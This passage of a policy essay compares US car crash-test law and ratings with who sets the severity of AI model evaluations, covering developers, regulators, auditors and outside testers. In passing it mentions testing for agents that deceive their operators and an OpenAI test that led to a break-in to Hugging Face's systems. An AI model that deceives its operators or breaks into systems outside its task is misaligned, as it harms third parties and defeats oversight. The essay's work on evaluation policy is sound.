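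Judge William Miller dissented. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", and that the agency could make carmakers help develop the test. He warned that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that could save many lives. Airbags did take much longer than planned, though the court was only partly responsible. According to a later ruling, *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, the 1972 rule had also run into trouble in Congress. The majority still had a good point about fairness, since a company could have faced penalties because of how stiff a dummy's neck was.

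If Congress required AI tests to be "objective", the choice between these two definitions would affect which tests a regulator could use. An automated attack that a laboratory can rerun thousands of times might satisfy the majority's definition. An attack by human experts would not, because no two experts work the same way, and neither would a test that relies on psychiatrists to grade conversations. Miller's definition would allow all three. Copying the 1966 wording into an AI law could therefore let developers challenge some of the most informative tests.

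### Fourteen nearly identical cars

Crash test results still varied with a better dummy. NHTSA repeatedly crashed near-identical Chevrolet Citations because of doubts that a single NCAP crash could show much about a car, as Machey and Gauthier explained in *Results, Analysis and Conclusions of NHTSA's 35 MPH Frontal Crash Test Repeatability* (1984). The following figures come from a later reanalysis of all 14 crashes.

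| Reading | Average | Standard deviation | Variation (share of average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's head injury score | 445 | 117 | 26% |
| Passenger's head injury score | 372 | 118 | 32% |
| Driver's chest acceleration | 41.6 g | 4.4 g | 10% |
| Passenger's chest acceleration | 33.7 g | 2.2 g | 7% |

Head scores vary more than chest readings partly because of the exponent in the head injury formula. If the head accelerates 10% harder for the same length of time, the score rises by about 27%.

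The laboratory also made a difference. *Repeatability of Frontal Offset Crash Tests* (Meyerson, Zuby and Lund, 1998), an IIHS paper on a program of 12 crashes, reports that one site consistently got the highest results and another the lowest. Nobody could fully explain the pattern. The driver's head score ranged from 522 to 954 on an older version of the measure. In most crashes the dummy's head hit the steering wheel, though not always in the same place, and in two it missed the wheel.

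All of these scores were below the limit of 1,000, so the variation would not have changed a verdict on the driver's head, but it could easily do so for a worse car. If a car model averaged 900 with the same 26% variation, about a third of its crashes would score over the limit. Testers can reduce this error by averaging several crashes, but NCAP normally crashes one car, and they would need seven to bring the uncertainty down from 26% to 10%.

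Offset tests may be more consistent. IIHS had tested seven models twice. Meyerson and colleagues could compare head scores for four of them, and each model's two results were very similar. But part of the Infiniti Q45's frame buckled in one crash, while in the other it stayed straight and pushed further into the space around the driver's feet.

GAO found too few repeat tests to judge how reliable the results were. It also found that the government had run only 145 tests between 1987 and 1992 to check whether cars met the legal standards. Carmakers certify their own cars, so the public relied mostly on the companies' own tests even where the law set the severity.

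AI testers can repeat an automated test much more cheaply than crash testers can repeat a crash. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time, 1,000 independent attempts give a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, which is less than a tenth of the result. Random variation is therefore a smaller problem than it is for head scores, and differences between testers' methods are probably a bigger problem.

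### Minimums and ratings

A legal minimum applies to every carmaker, so it has to get through public comment, White House review and possibly a lawsuit. A rating can set a higher standard on weaker evidence because carmakers don't have to meet it. Public Citizen wanted a faster NCAP crash test partly because a rating based on the same test the law requires gives carmakers less reason to exceed the minimum.

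A badly chosen minimum can force the same mistake on every car, while carmakers can ignore a badly chosen rating test and other raters can publish different ones. Ratings still put pressure on designs, as the cars with one strong side showed.

Rating programs can change faster than laws, but government programs often don't. NHTSA's consultation on a 40 mph NCAP crash test took 14 months and changed nothing. IIHS, which doesn't have to follow the same procedures, toughened two of its tests in 2021 and 2022.

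The insurers that fund IIHS pay for many of the injuries its tests are meant to prevent, so their interests overlap with those of people in cars. But the insurers aren't neutral. Albaum, who sat on the IIHS board for 18 years, was an officer of an insurer that campaigned for airbags. Insurers also don't always want harder tests. IIHS sided with carmakers against the 30 mph unbelted test in 2000 and the 40 mph rating test a few years later.

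### Who sets AI tests now

No AI law yet sets a test condition as specific as a 30 mph crash. The bodies that influence test severity differ in what they can require and whom they depend on.

| Body | Legal power | Access to models | Expertise | Funding and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Choose their own tests, within a few laws | Complete | Know their own models best | Profit from releasing the model |
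| Frontier Model Forum | None | Through its members | Members' researchers | Its members are the developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | None over developers | By agreement | Strong technical staff | Taxpayers; needs developers' cooperation |
| US government institute | No licensing power of its own | By agreement | Technical staff, with help from security agencies | Taxpayers; exposed to political pressure |
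| EU AI Office | Can demand information and access | By right, if it uses its powers | Own staff and outside scientists | Taxpayers; pressure to protect European industry |
| Standards bodies | None, unless a law adopts their work | Usually none | Volunteers from companies and universities | Companies pay many of the volunteers |
| US states | Can fine developers under their own laws | Mostly documents | Limited | Taxpayers; industry lobbying |
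| Independent evaluators | None | By agreement | Often strong | Donations, or fees from developers |
| Insurers | Only through contracts | Whatever a customer allows | Few past claims to learn from | Premiums; lose money if they must pay out |

The EU has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, and the European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But under the Code of Practice, developers still choose most of the test conditions. Companies that sign the code give the AI Office their safety frameworks, so officials mostly start with the developer's own plan.

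California's law also builds on these frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines help hold a cautious company to its promises, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares the law with similar legislation in New York and Illinois. Only the Illinois bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June, required outside audits.

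The US government has more influence in practice than its laws suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also write that a proposed licensing law requiring approval before a release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

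The US institute that tests models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is less secure. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, and in June a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. The White House also reviews car standards, but NHTSA has to publish those and defend them in court, whereas outsiders have nothing to challenge when officials discuss informally how hard to test a model.

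Standards bodies could turn today's test methods into detailed rules. A court or regulator might find these rules useful because many experts have agreed on them. The crash-test dummy specification of 1972 shows the danger, since its authors hadn't thought it precise enough to use as a legal test. Many AI benchmarks also began as research tools, and a lawmaker who writes one into a statute could repeat the mistake.

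Insurers are in a weaker position to set severity levels for AI than for cars, because they have millions of past car claims and none from an AI catastrophe. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that excludes a harm has little financial reason to test for it.

### Staying on the companies' good side

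IIHS can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the manufacturer. An AI evaluator can buy ordinary access to a released model, but a severe test often needs things that aren't for sale, such as an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or records of how the company monitors its models.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant evaluators access to their models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They may also have to share one capped connection, so they run out of attempts before finishing a large test. A developer who sets those limits has effectively set the severity of the test, even if the evaluator designs every question.

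A company that allows only a short testing period may be racing a competitor rather than trying to hide something. Either way, the evaluator has limited time to test, and it could lose access to the next model if it complains in public.

Brundage and colleagues found that developers can also substantially influence what outside assessments cover and whether they are published. A review can be critical even when the company has a veto, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report showed, but readers never learn about the reviews a company blocks.

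Some evaluators want access much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, before release. Testing at that stage would require even more cooperation from the developer, which makes a legal right of access more valuable.

### Developers set the tests and disclose them

A large advantage of letting developers set severity is speed, because they know their models best and can change a test within days of discovering a new attack. They also already have access to everything an outsider would have to request. If they publish the conditions and results, researchers can criticize them and rivals can copy the best methods. Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' safety frameworks and gave them scores from 8% to 34%. They calculated that a company that adopted the best practice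 of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so even the highest scorer could improve by copying others.

Those low scores are also the main argument against this approach. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others have an excuse to follow. Some commitments have weakened without a clear explanation. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, rates companies against its own ideal. A company with a low-scoring framework can still behave well, but the public can't rely on good behavior that the company never promised.

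Developers also try to shape the laws that would govern them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own proposal for federal regulation on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. Carmakers have always done the same, and their technical objections have sometimes been right, as they were about the 1972 dummy. Lawmakers need this advice, but they also need someone else with enough expertise to check it.

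### A regulator sets a floor

The best argument for a legal minimum is that careful testing takes time and money. A developer who spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to one who doesn't. If every developer has to meet the same minimum, none can gain an advantage by testing less than that.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a floor of this kind in October. Under her plan, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the standards, government and outside testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. An aide suggested that people with national security expertise might test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers might look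 for agents that deceive their operators. This division makes sense because few private testers can work with secret information about weapons, and governments have no similar advantage in studying deception.

Congress now has three serious bills on regulating advanced AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they prescribe. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license for each release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

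The main objection to a floor is that a regulator can choose badly for everyone, as happened with the early airbag rules. It may also lack the staff to choose well. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the bill gave a new under secretary many duties, including rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, but created the position in a single line of definitions. An office without enough engineers would probably adopt whatever tests developers already ran.

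A floor can also ban a whole class of product by accident. In the Chrysler case, the court sent back the rollover test because no soft-top convertible could keep a dummy's arms inside the car, and Congress had not meant to abolish convertibles. Similarly, if a safeguard test for AI assumes that attackers can retrain the model, almost no open-weight model will pass. But someone who buys a convertible mainly accepts a risk to the people inside it, whereas an open-weight model that helps build a weapon endangers people who never chose it. A regulator may have good reason to be stricter with open-weight models than the court was with convertibles, but it should decide that explicitly rather than ban them as a side effect of a test condition.

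### Raters compete above the floor

Independent raters could set harder tests than the law requires, as IIHS does. They could try new methods without persuading a government first, and if one rater chose a poor test, another could show why. Companies that did well would probably advertise their results. Competition might also produce separate ratings for different risks, which would be more useful than a single safety grade because a hospital may care most about false medical advice and a bank about hidden instructions in emails.

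Safety ratings work best when the customer bears the risk. People who buy a car with a good crash rating protect themselves and their passengers. But chatbot users get little personal benefit if their chatbot is slightly less useful to a terrorist, so many would pick a cheaper or more capable one. Ratings therefore seem better suited to failures that harm users than to catastrophes that harm everyone.

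Raters also need money. If developers pay them, a rater with easier tests may attract more business. If buyers or charities pay, the rater is more independent but still needs developers' permission to test anything beyond the public product. Competition among raters could raise standards only if developers had to give every qualified rater similar access and couldn't suppress results they disliked.

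### Auditors certify to graded levels

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims. Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence an audit provides.

At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the whole organization. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that a company had deceived them about anything important.

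The assurance levels don't measure test severity. An AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a company had run a very weak test. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by letting auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking only the company's. A certificate would be clearer if it stated the assurance level and the conditions of the main tests.

The best argument for auditors is that some important evidence can't safely be made public. An auditor could read the details of a biological weapons test or inspect a company's security without revealing either to attackers. Banks and investors already rely on accountants in much the same way. On the government's role, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI systems purely on faith in institutions. An audit helps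 only if its readers can see enough of the reasoning to know what the auditor checked.

The biggest weakness is that the audited company usually pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees accountants of public companies in the United States. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, and some work for a company that sells AI insurance, so their employers could profit from mandatory audits. But a purely self-interested group would probably have proposed weaker limits on auditors' conflicts of interest.

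Congress has considered several of these safeguards. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have required very large developers to hire a licensed auditor with access to unredacted material, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (*FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Each violation of the developers' reporting duties could have cost up to $1 million a day. The bill would also have required GAO to report every year on whether auditors were still independent of AI companies, according to another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*.

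An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, took a more questionable approach to liability. Auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But complete immunity removes one of the best reasons to be careful. A better compromise would be to cap damages, except for auditors who knowingly ignore a problem.

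The White House deadline raises a more immediate problem because if every leading developer has to hire an auditor by the end of December, the few qualified auditors will be in great demand. Some companies may get a quick review that looks much more reassuring than it should.

These proposals can work together because setting severity involves different kinds of decision. A regulator or legislature should decide how much risk the public should accept, since that is a political question. Outside testers can judge better than a legislature which attack best represents a skilled criminal, because the question is technical. An auditor can then check that the test took place as described. Under this arrangement, the developer does not need to choose the pass mark for its own product.

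### People who aren't in the room

Car safety law gives outsiders several ways to take part. Anyone can petition NHTSA for a new standard, and the agency has 120 days to grant or deny the request, though writing the standard can take far longer. In the Chrysler case, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, filed an argument supporting the airbag rule. It warned that throwing out the rule because of a faulty dummy would let "the tail wag the dog". The judges had to answer this argument, though they disagreed with it.

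These rights help only people who know they have something to complain about. A right to comment wouldn't have helped parents who had never heard of the child dummy's terrible results in the first NCAP crashes.

The gap is wider for AI. People who could die in an attack planned with a chatbot may never have used one, and many live in countries with no say over its developer. Hugging Face wasn't involved in the OpenAI test that led to a break-in to its own systems. Consumer groups could argue with NHTSA about head injury scores because they could see them, but they can't easily dispute a test of biological weapons knowledge if the questions, answers and pass mark are all secret.

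State attorneys general could represent some of these people. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let them receive reports of serious incidents and help enforce the law. But ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the same bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. That leaves states free to protect people whom a federal test leaves out, but it also means developers have to follow several sets of rules.

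Another option is a public advocate who can see the confidential results. Many US states already pay a consumer advocate to represent households when electricity companies ask to raise prices. An AI advocate could read the test plans before a release, ask why testers had left out a language or age group, and publish an objection without revealing dangerous details. The advocate would need a guaranteed budget and technical staff, or the developer's experts would win most of the arguments.

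### Setting levels while the science is young

Many researchers worry that fixing test levels now would lock in immature science. The history of crash testing partly supports this worry. Standard 208 kept its 30 mph belted test for decades, and its 25 mph test, meant to be temporary, lasted much longer than intended. AI methods become outdated much faster, so a benchmark that is difficult when legislators start writing a law may be useless by the time the law takes effect.

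If nobody sets a standard level, developers choose one each time they test. Waiting for better science therefore leaves the existing levels in place, including the weak ones. Waiting can also lead to deaths, as the delay to airbags shows. A lasting requirement for automatic protection didn't come until 1984, 12 years after the Chrysler ruling. Some people who died in the meantime would probably have survived with an airbag, although the early designs would have killed others.

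A law can set the parts of a test in stages. It could immediately require developers to report their test conditions, keep full transcripts and give qualified outsiders access, since none of these depends on knowing the best attack method. A regulator could set the number of attempts and the elicitation methods in rules that it reviews every few months. It could add pass marks for ordinary failures later, once testers have compared scores with harm in use. For catastrophes, that evidence may never come, so the regulator would have to start with a cautious limit based on a threat model and explain its reasons.

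The proposals already contain some protection against outdated tests. The main requirements of the Great American AI Act draft would expire after three years, and auditors could lose their licenses for using obsolete methods. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when its important assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. But a divided Congress could let a useful law expire. The power to strengthen a test quickly also lets a regulator weaken it quickly, which is a good reason to require published evidence for changes in either direction.

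Some parts of a test should stay fixed for a while. The Chrysler court wanted NHTSA to specify its dummy in enough detail that different laboratories would get comparable results, and the agency had already acknowledged that it could fix the design in blueprints. An AI regulator could keep one small automated test unchanged for several years to compare models, and regularly update the tests that determine whether a company may release a model.
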